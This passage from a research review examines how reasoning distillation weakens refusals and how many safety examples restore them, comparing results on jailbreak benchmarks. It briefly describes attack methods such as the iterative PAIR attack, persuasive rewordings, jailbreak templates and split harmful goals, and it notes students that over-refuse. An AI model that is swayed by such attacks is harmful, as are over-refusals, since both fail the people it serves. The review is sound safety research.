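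Runs with larger doses of safety data also took more gradient steps, since every run lasted five epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues' recipe raises the learning rate over the first 5% of steps and then lowers it gradually to zero, so a longer run spends more steps at high learning rates. These differences can't plausibly explain the effect of the smallest dose, which added only 15 steps, but they would complicate any comparison among the larger doses. A control run with 50 extra harmless examples, written in the same style as STAR-1, would show how much of the effect comes from the refusals.

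The safety tests also used short traces of 500 tokens, while the student could think for up to 8,000 tokens in mathematics and science. A STAR-1 trace fits into 500 tokens, but a typical s1 trace does not. SAFE-S1.1-7B can evidently refuse after a short trace, but these tests don't show whether it would still refuse after several thousand tokens of reasoning, which is the most important question for the missing-coverage explanation.

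### Preventing the loss or repairing it

SAFE-S1.1-7B may never have lost its refusals, because safety examples were mixed into its training data throughout. It started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which still refused harmful requests. The 50 examples could have preserved that ability rather than restored it, in which case "fraction recovered" measures how much safety the student kept.

This weakens the result as evidence against forgetting. Mixing in safety examples should largely prevent forgetting, so a low ASR might be expected even if forgetting is why safety is lost. Ruling out forgetting would require training a student on the examples after it has stopped refusing.

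Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that the student loses its knowledge of each kind of harm separately. STAR-1 has eight categories, so a random 50 examples include about six from each. Those six would have to protect everything the student knew about, say, privacy or criminal behaviour, including requests that look nothing like them. It seems more likely that the examples preserved or taught something general, such as checking whether a request is allowed before answering it. The experiment can't test this directly, because the random subsets probably covered every category. A better test would leave one category out of the training data and then test the student on it.

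Yong and Bach report the ASR only for the finished models. Tracking it during training would help to show whether the safety examples prevented the loss of safety or reversed it. If the student's ASR stayed low throughout, the examples prevented the loss. If it rose in the first epoch and then fell, the student lost its refusals and regained them.

### Fifty examples against larger safety datasets

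Yong and Bach compare their Llama student with models trained by four other methods. Two of the methods are fine-tuning, one on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples and the other on SafeChain. The other two, from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses and is rewarded for good ones. RECAP, the method that paper introduces, starts some of the model's traces with flawed reasoning from another model, so that the model earns a high reward only if it corrects course. DAPO is the same kind of training without the flawed beginnings. Both used 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that invite over-refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems.

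Fifty examples appear to do nearly as well as 1,000. But when Peng and colleagues tested the same four methods on DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the results only partly matched these.

| Method | StrongREJECT ASR, Yong and Bach | StrongREJECT ASR, Peng and colleagues | WildJailbreak ASR, Yong and Bach | WildJailbreak ASR, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 STAR-1 examples, mixed in | 8.1% | not tested | 24.6% | not tested |
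| All of STAR-1 | 7.8% | 23.0% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| SafeChain | 22.3% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 53.4% |
| DAPO | 3.2% | 3.2% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| RECAP | 0.3% | 0.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The DAPO and RECAP figures match those in the earlier paper to the decimal, so Yong and Bach probably took them from there. If so, those rows describe a student distilled on 800,000 samples, not 1,000, and a different judge, GPT-4o, scored its answers. The two judges probably differ in strictness. Peng and colleagues found that 42.2% of the untreated R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers on StrongREJECT were unsafe, while Yong and Bach report between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models they tested, including this one. RECAP's ASR might therefore be higher under Yong and Bach's judge.

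The STAR-1 and SafeChain rows don't match, and Yong and Bach don't state which student the rows describe. The scores for 50 examples and all of STAR-1 differ by 0.3 points, which amounts to a single StrongREJECT request. Such a small difference would be good evidence that the other 950 examples add little if both runs had used the same student and the same stage of training, but the table doesn't show that they did. The four Qwen runs test this more fairly, despite the missing values.

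Yong and Bach conclude more narrowly from the WildJailbreak scores that safety data needs to include disguised requests, and that additional plainly worded ones won't solve the problem. Their evidence is that the full STAR-1 dataset leaves an ASR of 21.4%, close to the 24.6% left by 50 examples. RECAP's lower ASR is consistent with this conclusion, but RECAP differs from the other methods in too many ways to attribute its success to any one difference.

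### Joint training of a computer-use agent

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a mixing experiment that does control for training length. Their student, Qwen3.5-9B, is a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard actions. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of ordinary tasks from a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus. This resembles reasoning distillation, except that the student copies sequences of actions and doesn't write long reasoning traces.

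The full dataset has 2,740 demonstrations, of which 2,199 show ordinary tasks. Another 460 show the agent noticing a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or an imitation website, and completing the task safely. The remaining 81, or 3.0%, are hand-picked refusals for cases where the user's goal is harmful or the task can't be finished safely. Each decision by the agent is a separate training item, and a refusal probably takes fewer decisions than a spreadsheet task, so refusals may make up less than 3% of the training signal.

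Kang and colleagues gave every mixture the same number of fine-tuning steps. They then measured task success on OSWorld, a set of 361 ordinary desktop tasks, and attack avoidance on OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which a harmless-looking instruction can lead to harm.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-9B) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
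| Ordinary tasks and hazard handling | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals account for nearly all of the gain. Adding them to the other two kinds of data raised avoidance from 13.0% to 66.3%, while adding the 460 hazard demonstrations to ordinary tasks raised it by only about six points. The last three avoidance scores are too close to tell apart, because each has a margin of error of about five points and Kang and colleagues report a single training seed. Adding more refusals did not improve safety further and may have reduced task success, although the drop from 49.7% to 43.2% on 361 tasks could be partly chance.

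The avoidance score also counts attacks that fail because the agent lacks skill, which is a known weakness. The agent trained on ordinary tasks and refusals avoided ten times as many attacks as the one trained on ordinary tasks alone. Lack of skill can't explain much of that difference, because the two agents completed about the same number of OSWorld tasks.

The study shows that adding safety data can have a large effect when training length stays the same, which Yong and Bach's design does not quite establish. It is less useful for explaining how safety is lost, because Qwen3.5-9B avoided only 5.0% of attacks before this training, as did the model that supplied the demonstrations. A few dozen refusals produced careful behaviour in a setting where the student had shown hardly any, so a large gain from 50 examples needn't mean that s1.1-7B had kept its earlier refusal behaviour.

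Kang and colleagues think the original model lacked training on when to stop a task, and that the refusals taught it this. They caution against concluding that it was unable to refuse. If so, the agent extended its ability to refuse from conversation to a new setting, much as a distilled student must extend refusal to the end of a reasoning trace under the missing-coverage explanation.

They also continued training the model with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone. Task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%. Attack avoidance fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, which is well within the margin of error. Further capability training, at least of this kind and length, did not undo the effect of the safety examples.

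### Larger shares and larger recipes

More safety data in the mixture doesn't always make a model safer. *GR-SAP* (2026) varied the ratio of safety data from 0 to 0.3 while fine-tuning two chat models on mathematics problems. A ratio of 0.1 worked best. For OLMo2 trained on the MATH problem set, it lowered the harmfulness score on WildJailbreak from 3.02% to 1.38%. As the ratio approached 0.3, the scores usually rose again, and for Llama 3 trained on the easier GSM8K problems, the score went from 0.86% to 8.07%. *GR-SAP* attributes this to too much added data shifting the model away from its original behaviour.

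*DataRx* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GSM8K and suggests that the quality of the safety examples matters. A few examples from the Aegis safety dataset cut the ASR significantly, though adding more sometimes raised it again. Safety got worse as the share of examples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, grew.

These experiments don't show that the same reversal happens in reasoning distillation, because they use ordinary fine-tuning on short solutions and the OLMo2 model had lost little safety to begin with. Yong and Bach report no such reversal with doses of up to a third of the mixture. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the curve stays flat beyond the tested doses.

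Developers of large open models have the harder problem of deciding how much safety data a larger training set needs. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes an open recipe for reasoning data, reports that OpenThinker3-7B became less safe after being trained without safety data. Its developers recommend adding safety data in future versions. Yong and Bach's result doesn't show how much to add, because they always used 1,000 reasoning examples. If the number of safety examples matters, 50 might also be enough for a dataset the size of DeepSeek's, which has 800,000 samples, but if the proportion matters, a dataset that size would need 40,000.

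## Experiments that add safety examples after distillation

In a repair experiment, researchers start with a finished reasoning model that has lost most of its refusals. They measure how often it gives unsafe answers, fine-tune it again on safety examples, and repeat the test. The change between the two tests measures recovery. SAFE-S1.1-7B may never have lost its refusals, so its results may not measure recovery.

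The order of training also favours the safety examples, because they fill all or most of the last stage and no later training can undo their effect. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) reports a similar effect outside safety. When a model trained first on solutions without reasoning traces and then on solutions with them, the second stage partly overwrote the first. Training on both kinds at once avoided this. In a repair experiment, the model learns to reason first, so the safety examples may partly overwrite its reasoning.

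The number of safety examples needed to repair a distilled model varies widely between experiments. Ten examples did nearly as well as a thousand in one experiment, but a hundred did clearly worse than a thousand in another.

### Ten examples against a thousand

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three datasets, and separately on each full dataset. STAR-1 and DirectRefusal have 1,000 examples each. R1-ACT has 959, of which 859 contain harmful requests. In those 859, the trace includes a judgment that the request is harmful and ends with a fixed sentence, and the answer is empty.

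The safety rates below are averages over JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The untreated student's average is 38.3%. The fourth column is the gain from ten examples divided by the gain from the full dataset. For STAR-1, this is (98.2 − 38.3) / (98.4 − 38.3). The last column is the fraction recovered on StrongREJECT alone, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the reference model.

| Dataset | Safety rate, 10 examples | Safety rate, full dataset | Share of full gain reached with 10 | Fraction recovered with 10, StrongREJECT |
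|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 1.06 |
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 83% | 0.88 |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 83% | 0.66 |

With STAR-1, the other 990 examples made almost no difference. Training on all 1,000 instead of ten produced five more safe responses to the 313 StrongREJECT requests and seven fewer to the 250 WildJailbreak requests. The average for the student trained on ten R1-ACT examples overstates its safety. That student still gave unsafe responses to about a quarter of the plainly worded StrongREJECT requests, but its score of 96.8% on WildJailbreak raised the average.

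If the results from the full datasets are the ceiling, the exponential formula used for the two hypothetical students gives a *k* of about 2 for STAR-1 and about 6 for the other two. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two measured doses. Xie and colleagues also trained students on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples, but they report only the effect on reasoning. They don't report repeated draws of the ten examples, so a different ten might give a different result.

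Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the student already has, although they limit the claim to "surface-level" safety, meaning refusal behaviour. The result is evidence against a simple form of forgetting. Ten examples can't reteach a student about each of the 100 kinds of misuse in JailbreakBench, yet all three students trained on ten examples were safe on at least 93% of them.

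The WildJailbreak scores fit suppression less well, since the ten-example students were safe on 85.6% to 98.4% of those prompts, far above the original Qwen model's 56.8%. The R1-ACT student also did much better on disguised requests than on plain ones, whereas Qwen did far better on plain ones, as one would expect of a model that can be fooled.

Very broad refusal could produce such scores, and a fourth test supports this suspicion. Xie and colleagues gave the students 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and scored the answers with a classifier built for that dataset. The share of harmful answers was 55.1% for the student without added safety examples and 18.6% for Qwen. With STAR-1 it fell to 3.1% after ten examples but only to 17.1% after 1,000. With R1-ACT it was 28.8% after ten and 40.0% after 959. Only DirectRefusal did better with more examples, at 1.2% compared with 5.7% after ten. The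 ten-example STAR-1 and R1-ACT students also refused more of XSTest's borderline questions than the students trained on the full datasets. They may have looked safer on BeaverTails because they were less selective about what they refused.

### A hundred examples against a thousand

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports that another student, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, needs more safety examples. The researchers trained it on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. With 1,000, the ASR was substantially lower than with 100 for every kind of trace they compared, and needless refusals rose slightly. They consider 1,000 examples sufficient.

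The researchers combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates to make 4,000 disguised training prompts. They used a classifier called ReasoningShield to discard unsafe responses, then drew the safety examples at random from the rest. Their standard recipe adds 100 harmless questions from XSTest to limit over-refusal.

The test used 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, another benchmark. Each question was asked in its plain form, in a form reworded to be more persuasive (PAP), and through an iterative attack (PAIR). In PAIR, another language model reads the student's responses and uses them to improve its next attempt. Exact results are available for the student with no added safety examples and for the one with 1,000, while results for other amounts appear only in a chart.

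| Safety data | ASR, plain questions | ASR, PAP | ASR, PAIR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 64% | 66% | 63.3% |
| 1,000 examples, traces from a strict safety prompt | 4% | 4% | 12% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 examples, short traces | 4% | 2% | 16% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 examples, traces that check a list of harms | 12% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |

Each question counts for two percentage points, so small differences between the rows mean little. The overall effect of adding 1,000 safety examples is far too large to be chance.

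The data is less varied than the number of examples suggests. If the classifier discarded responses evenly across questions, 100 randomly chosen prompts would cover about 80 of the 200 underlying questions, and 1,000 would cover nearly all of them, about five times each. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples therefore adds some new questions, but mostly adds new disguised versions of questions already in the set. Those versions may be the kind of data that best helps a student model resist PAP and PAIR.

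The smallest training set may also have had a lower proportion of safety examples. If the researchers kept the 100 harmless questions in every set, safety examples made up half of the smallest set and 91% of the set with 1,000 safety examples.

The researchers also tested learning rates of 1e-6, 5e-6, 5e-5 and 1e-4. A rate of 5e-6 gave the lowest or nearly the lowest ASR for each kind of trace. At 1e-6, the ASR was substantially higher, although reasoning was slightly better. At the two highest rates, the student became both less safe and worse at reasoning. Whether a fixed set of safety examples works can therefore depend on the learning rate.

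### Forty times as much SafeChain data

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of doses to test whether the quality of safety data matters more than its quantity. They fine-tuned two R1-Distill students on either 1,000 random items from SafeChain or all 40,000. About 447 and 17,888 of these items, respectively, are safety examples, and the rest are harmless requests. The averages cover StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and 370 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

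| Training data | Average safety rate, 1.5B student | Average safety rate, 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 items | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 items | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 items | 90.3% | 93.3% |

The first 1,000 items produced about 85% of the full dataset's gain in the smaller student and 86% in the larger one. The remaining 39,000 added 5.2 points for the smaller student and 3.5 for the larger. Most of that additional gain came from JailbreakBench, where the 1.5B student's safety rate rose from 43% to 63%. On StrongREJECT, both students were slightly less safe after 40,000 items than after 1,000.

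This also tested longer training, since the full dataset takes 1,565 gradient steps, compared with 40 for 1,000 items. Neither more data nor more steps brought the students near the level that STAR-1 reached in 40 steps. Students trained on SafeChain seem to level off at about 71%, so a student can still be unsafe at the point where more of the same data adds little.

The ceiling counts against two of the explanations. If the 7B student had forgotten how to refuse and only needed practice, nearly 18,000 examples should have taught it more than STAR-1's 1,000 did. If almost any safety example could release a suppressed ability, SafeChain should have brought the student back to about the level of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 80.7%. SafeChain closed only about 71% of the gap between the student and that level, whereas STAR-1 raised the student well above it. What the examples demonstrate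 evidently matters, and SafeChain's traces contain no reasoning from a safety policy.

### Why ten can be enough in one study and a hundred too few in another

The two dose thresholds can't lie on a single curve. With a *k* of 6, the higher of the values estimated from Xie and colleagues' results, a student would make practically all of its progress long before 100 examples, and increasing the number to 1,000 would change almost nothing. Something other than the number of examples must explain why the studies' results differ.

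#### How far training moves the student

A small dataset usually means few gradient steps, so a student can fail to improve because it trained too little on its examples. AdamW, the optimiser that Xie and colleagues used, typically changes each parameter by about the learning rate or less per step, however large the error on the examples. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps therefore gives a crude limit on how much training can change each parameter, and a rough way to compare runs.

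| Student and safety data | Learning rate (millionths) | Steps per epoch | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, 10 examples | 50 | 1 to 10 | 50 to 500 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 100 examples | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 1,000 examples | 5 | 23 | 115 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 1 | 23 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, all of STAR-1 | 10 | 8 | 80 |

The first row is a range because Xie and colleagues don't give the batch size for these runs. The next three rows use the Tsinghua group's batch size of 48 and are calculated as if the 100 harmless questions were always present. The products also don't account for the rate gradually decreasing during training.

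Even at the bottom of its range, the ten-example run could move its student twice as far per epoch as the run with 100 examples. The second and fourth rows are also nearly equal. One is the run with 100 examples, which proved too few, and the other is the run with 1,000 examples at a learning rate that proved too low. Both left a substantially higher ASR than the run with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of 5 millionths. The 100 examples may therefore have failed because the student took too few steps on them. Training on them for five or ten times as many epochs would test this.

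An earlier version of *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* supports this reading. It reports results for nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs, each with 1,000 safety examples. Short traces worked with a low rate and few epochs, while long traces needed a higher rate or more epochs. When the training set contained only safety examples, one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ left the ASR too high for some kinds of trace, so 1,000 examples can be too few when the learning rate is low and training is short.

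A higher learning rate doesn't explain everything, though. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was less safe at 50 millionths, the rate Xie and colleagues used, than at 5 millionths. Evidently, either the two students react differently to large updates or the harder tests detect damage that Xie's tests miss. A high rate may also work well for ten examples, which allow only a few steps, but cause harm over the longer run that 1,000 examples require.

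Nobody has shown that ten examples would still be enough for s1.1-7B at a learning rate of 5 or 10 millionths. Xie and colleagues used 10 millionths in their QLoRA runs, but always with the full DirectRefusal dataset, and the results are hard to interpret. The run trained on the original examples failed, but a run with identical settings reached 98.7% when trained on examples that the student had reworded, so learning rate alone can't explain the failure. Five of the failed run's eight scores also match the untreated student's to the decimal, including one based on 12,032 questions, so the run may have had a technical fault.

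#### What the tests demand

Xie and colleagues tested their students on fixed lists of prompts. WildJailbreak contains disguised requests, but unlike PAIR's prompts, they don't change based on the student's responses.

This can change whether a dose looks sufficient. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports the Tsinghua group's own tests of the 7B student that Wang and colleagues had trained on all of STAR-1. The student gave no unsafe answers to the 50 plain questions, but its ASR was 14% under PAP and 42% under PAIR. The 32B version had similar results, with 0% on the plain questions, 12% under PAP and 46% under PAIR. So 1,000 STAR-1 examples are more than are needed for plain requests, where ten might be enough, but they are too few, or the wrong kind, to protect against PAIR.

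The second possibility looks more likely. A student trained on 1,000 of the Tsinghua group's disguised requests, with traces from the strict safety prompt, had an ASR of 12% under PAIR. RealSafe-R1-7B, which other researchers had trained from the same R1-Distill model on 15 times as many safety examples (15,000), had an ASR of 8%, a difference of two questions out of 50.

Other tests are difficult because the student has to infer what the user wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) splits a harmful goal into fragments that the student must find and combine. STAR-1 training made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refuse more of these requests, but not reliably. This fits the missing-coverage explanation, because STAR-1's traces identify the harm at the outset and so don't show a student how to stop when the harm becomes clear only after several steps of reasoning.

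The gap between the studies might largely disappear if the ten-example students were tested with PAIR. Xie and colleagues' result would then show how quickly a student learns to refuse requests it can easily recognise as harmful.

#### Students and judges

The s1.1 students had far less reasoning training than the R1-Distill students, so a short safety stage may change them more easily. The Tsinghua group suggested this to explain why safety training hurt the reasoning of s1.1-3B but left that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B largely intact. It could also make refusals easier to restore in the s1.1 students.

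The earlier version of the Tsinghua group's paper provides some evidence for this. The group trained both kinds of student on 1,000 safety examples with DeepSeek-R1's ordinary traces, mixed with 4,000 mathematics problems. The average ASR fell from 63.3% to 38.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 82.0% to 38.0% for s1.1-14B and from 81.3% to 16.7% for s1.1-3B. The s1.1 students improved more, but their ASRs were also higher to begin with. With traces from the strict safety prompt, all three students ended at 4.7%, so the choice of student matters less when the examples are good.

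Safety gains differ between model sizes partly because the models start at different safety rates. STAR-1 raised the average safety rate of Wang and colleagues' 1.5B student by 54.5 points from 35.8%, and that of their 32B student by 27.7 points from 68.4%. All five of their students finished between 90.3% and 96.1%.

The student's model family may matter more. *Beyond SFT* (2025) trained Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview on STAR-1 and found that its average safety score rose by only 0.02, much less than that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The paper's explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's reasoning traces, so they suit students that learned from DeepSeek. An amount of safety data that works for one of those students may therefore not work for others. A small gain could also mean that the model was already fairly safe.

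The choice of judge probably explains little of the disagreement, because Xie and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the Tsinghua group all used versions of Llama Guard for their main results. Xie and colleagues' manual corrections would raise their safety rates somewhat, but would do so at both doses.

### Whether mixing needs less data than later repair

In the published results, restoring safety after distillation appears to take fewer examples than preserving it during distillation, but the experiments differed in other ways. Ten STAR-1 examples added after distillation left s1.1-7B with unsafe responses to 1.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 4.9% when 50 examples were mixed into distillation. The mixing experiment used a stricter judge and a learning rate one-fifth as high. It also tested no fewer than 50 examples, so ten might have worked equally well.

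When safety examples are mixed into the distillation data, they also share batches with reasoning examples, which pull the parameters towards solving problems. In a repair run, every batch contains only safety examples. This should make each one more effective, but it also removes the data that teaches the student when to help.

The earlier version of *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* compared safety training after distillation with and without the 4,000 mathematics problems. Without them, students trained on short traces quickly began to over-refuse more as the learning rate or number of epochs increased. A fair comparison would therefore have to hold over-refusal constant, because a student that refuses too readily needs very few safety examples to score well on harmful requests.

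The closest direct comparison between adding safety data during training and adding it afterwards comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries, which raised its ASR from 0% to 15.4%. When safety data was used during the fine-tuning, the ASR ended at 12.0% with a method called Lisa and 6.9% with BackdoorAlign, which attaches a secret trigger phrase to its safety examples. Adding a single safety example after the fine-tuning instead brought the ASR back to 0%. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the ASR was 3.9% with BackdoorAlign and 0% when safety examples were added afterwards, although OpenAI's service required at least ten examples.

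Zhang and colleagues chose the single example from a set of 256 harmful requests and refusals written by the original Llama model. An algorithm searched for the example that would best restore the damaged model's original responses to harmful requests while preserving its new skill. The student then trained on it for ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The methods that worked during fine-tuning used different examples in different amounts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

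A repair can require very little data. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B was made. Training on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 12.1% to 98.8%, and one safety example then lowered it to 10.0%. They explain this through the gradients, the directions in which training examples push the parameters. Safety examples push mostly in a few shared directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful examples, so one well-chosen example can have much of the effect of many. If this holds after reasoning distillation, which they didn't test, it would also help explain why ten STAR-1 examples matched 1,000. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on short solutions to school mathematics problems raised its ASR by only 2.4 points, so the damage from reasoning distillation may be of another kind.

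None of these studies uses the same student and matched data to compare mixing safety examples into distillation with adding them afterwards. A fair test would distil Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the s1.1 data twice, once with ten STAR-1 examples mixed in and once without, and then repair the second student with the same ten. Both students would need the same learning rate, number of passes over the safety examples and tests, including PAIR and XSTest. A third run could mix in the ten examples only during the last epoch of distillation. If this student did as well as the repaired one, the advantage of later repair would come from its timing, and if it did worse, the advantage would come from batches that contain only safety examples.

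## Experiments that change the safety examples but not their number

A thousand safety examples can restore nearly all of a distilled student's refusals or none of them, depending on what the responses contain. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* showed this by fine-tuning the same four students on each of six kinds of response to one pool of harmful requests.

### One pool of requests, six kinds of response

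Each set had 1,000 safety examples, drawn from the same 4,000 disguised requests, plus the 100 harmless XSTest questions. DeepSeek-R1 generated three of the sets, and only its instructions differed. It produced the ordinary traces without special instructions. The second set used a mild safety prompt, with instructions to watch for legal and ethical risks and to refuse when they were obvious. The third used a strict prompt, with instructions to refuse at once, without looking for other ways to fulfil the request, even if the user presented it as fiction.

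GPT-4o wrote two more sets, one with short traces and one with traces that go through a fixed list of eight kinds of harm. In the last set, the traces are empty and every answer is the same one-sentence apology.

The table gives the average ASR over plain questions, persuasive rewordings (PAP) and the iterative attack (PAIR).

| Safety examples | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
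|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary DeepSeek-R1 traces | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| Mild safety prompt | 14.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Strict safety prompt | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short traces | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| List of harms | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| No reasoning | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

Each figure is based on 150 responses, so differences of a few points mean little. But the 7B student's ASR ranges from 4.0% to 63.3% across the six sets, even though all six cover the same 200 harmful questions. This is evidence against a simple version of forgetting, because a student that had only forgotten which requests are harmful should have learned about equally well from each set.

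Longer reasoning did not help, since the ordinary traces were the longest of the three kinds and worked least well. They average 566 tokens including their answers, compared with 397 for the strict prompt and 155 for the short traces.

The choice of teacher also affected the ASR, but less than the instructions did. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the 7B student's teacher, the ASR was 30.0% with ordinary traces and 14.7% with the strict prompt. Short traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave 14.7%, twice the ASR with GPT-4o's short traces. The strict prompt and the short traces gave a lower ASR than ordinary traces, whichever model wrote them.

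### Weak vacillation

The ordinary traces did poorly even though ReasoningShield, the Tsinghua group's safety classifier, had passed them all. To find out why, the group had OpenAI's o3 model label the traces for the five risky patterns. Filtering with ReasoningShield made most of the patterns much rarer, but one rose from 33% of the traces to 66%.

The group calls this pattern weak vacillation. The model writing the trace clearly rejects the harmful part of the request, then considers how much of the harmless framing to keep, such as a persona, a story or an output format. For example, if a user asks for a detective story that includes real instructions for making a weapon, the model rules out the instructions but still plans to write the scene. In strong vacillation, the model wavers over whether to give the instructions.

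The group tested the effect of weak vacillation by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of 250 examples. The ASR was 45.0% with examples that had only gone through ReasoningShield. Excluding examples with any of the other risky patterns did not lower it. Also excluding those with weak vacillation cut the ASR to 21.0%.

This makes sense for jailbreaks, which consist largely of harmless text around a harmful request. A student that has learned to comply with the harmless part is already partly complying with the jailbreak, and it may not leave out the harmful part as reliably as DeepSeek-R1 does.

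The test doesn't fully isolate the pattern. Only about 264 of the 4,000 examples (6.6%) had no risky pattern, and the clean set used nearly all of them. DeepSeek-R1 probably writes hesitant reasoning more often for some jailbreak templates than for others, so the clean set probably also had a different mix of requests. The strict safety prompt gives better evidence of the pattern's effect. It discourages hesitation while the teacher is writing, so the group didn't have to discard most of the requests, and it lowered the ASR in all four students.

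### Refusals without reasoning

If the missing-coverage explanation is right, answer-only refusals should work poorly unless the student stops writing traces. This was true of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After training on a thousand refusals with empty traces, its average ASR was 63.3%, and even on plain questions its ASR rose from 60% to 62%.

The responses that the Tsinghua group examined suggest how this happens. The trained student leaves its reasoning trace empty and apologises when it recognises a request as harmful, but otherwise it writes a trace and may then give a harmful answer. The examples taught it to refuse instead of reasoning, so they don't help once it has started to reason.

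The empty-trace set also had far fewer refusal tokens than the short-trace set. Its 1,000 refusals average 17 tokens each, for a total of 17,000, while the 100 harmless examples average about 1,430 each, for a total of about 143,000. Refusals therefore made up about 11% of the tokens in this set, compared with 52% in the short-trace set. If training gave every token equal weight, the student learned mostly from harmless questions with long traces. The failure may therefore be due partly to the small share of refusal tokens and partly to the missing reasoning.

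Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with STAR-1. They removed the reasoning from all 1,000 examples but kept the answers, then trained three distilled students and three ordinary chat models on each version. The table shows average safety rates over their four tests.

| Student | Untreated | STAR-1 | STAR-1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
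| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

All three distilled students did better when the safety examples included reasoning, while all three chat models did better with answers alone. Missing coverage explains this well. A chat model normally answers straight away, so answer-only refusals cover everything it has to learn, while a distilled student must also learn to move from a reasoning trace to a refusal. But the reversal could also occur because models learn more from examples in their usual format, which would explain which repair works best but not why the students stopped refusing.

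The value of the reasoning also varies widely between students. Without it, the 1.5B Qwen student made only 34% of the gain it made with full STAR-1, the 7B Qwen student 71% and the 8B Llama student 87%. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to model size. That is plausible for the two Qwen students, but the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama students are almost the same size, so the difference between them more likely comes from the model family. The Tsinghua group's results support this, since empty-trace refusals lowered the Llama student's ASR by 25 points but did not lower the 7B Qwen student's.

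#### Why the two studies disagree about the same student

Wang and colleagues and the Tsinghua group each trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 1,000 refusals without reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model's safety rate on StrongREJECT rose from 36.1% to 88.8%, but in the Tsinghua group's, the model became no safer, even on plainly worded questions.

One likely reason is that STAR-1's answers often explain briefly what is wrong with the particular request, so some of the reasoning remains when the trace is removed. The Tsinghua group's students were trained on only one fixed sentence as the answer.

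The harmless examples may matter even more. STAR-1 has none, so a student trained on it without reasoning gets no long traces during this stage and could easily learn to skip them altogether. The Tsinghua group's student was still trained on long traces for harmless questions, which would have kept it reasoning whenever a request didn't look harmful at first. Neither group reports how often its students still wrote traces for harmful test requests, so this is a guess.

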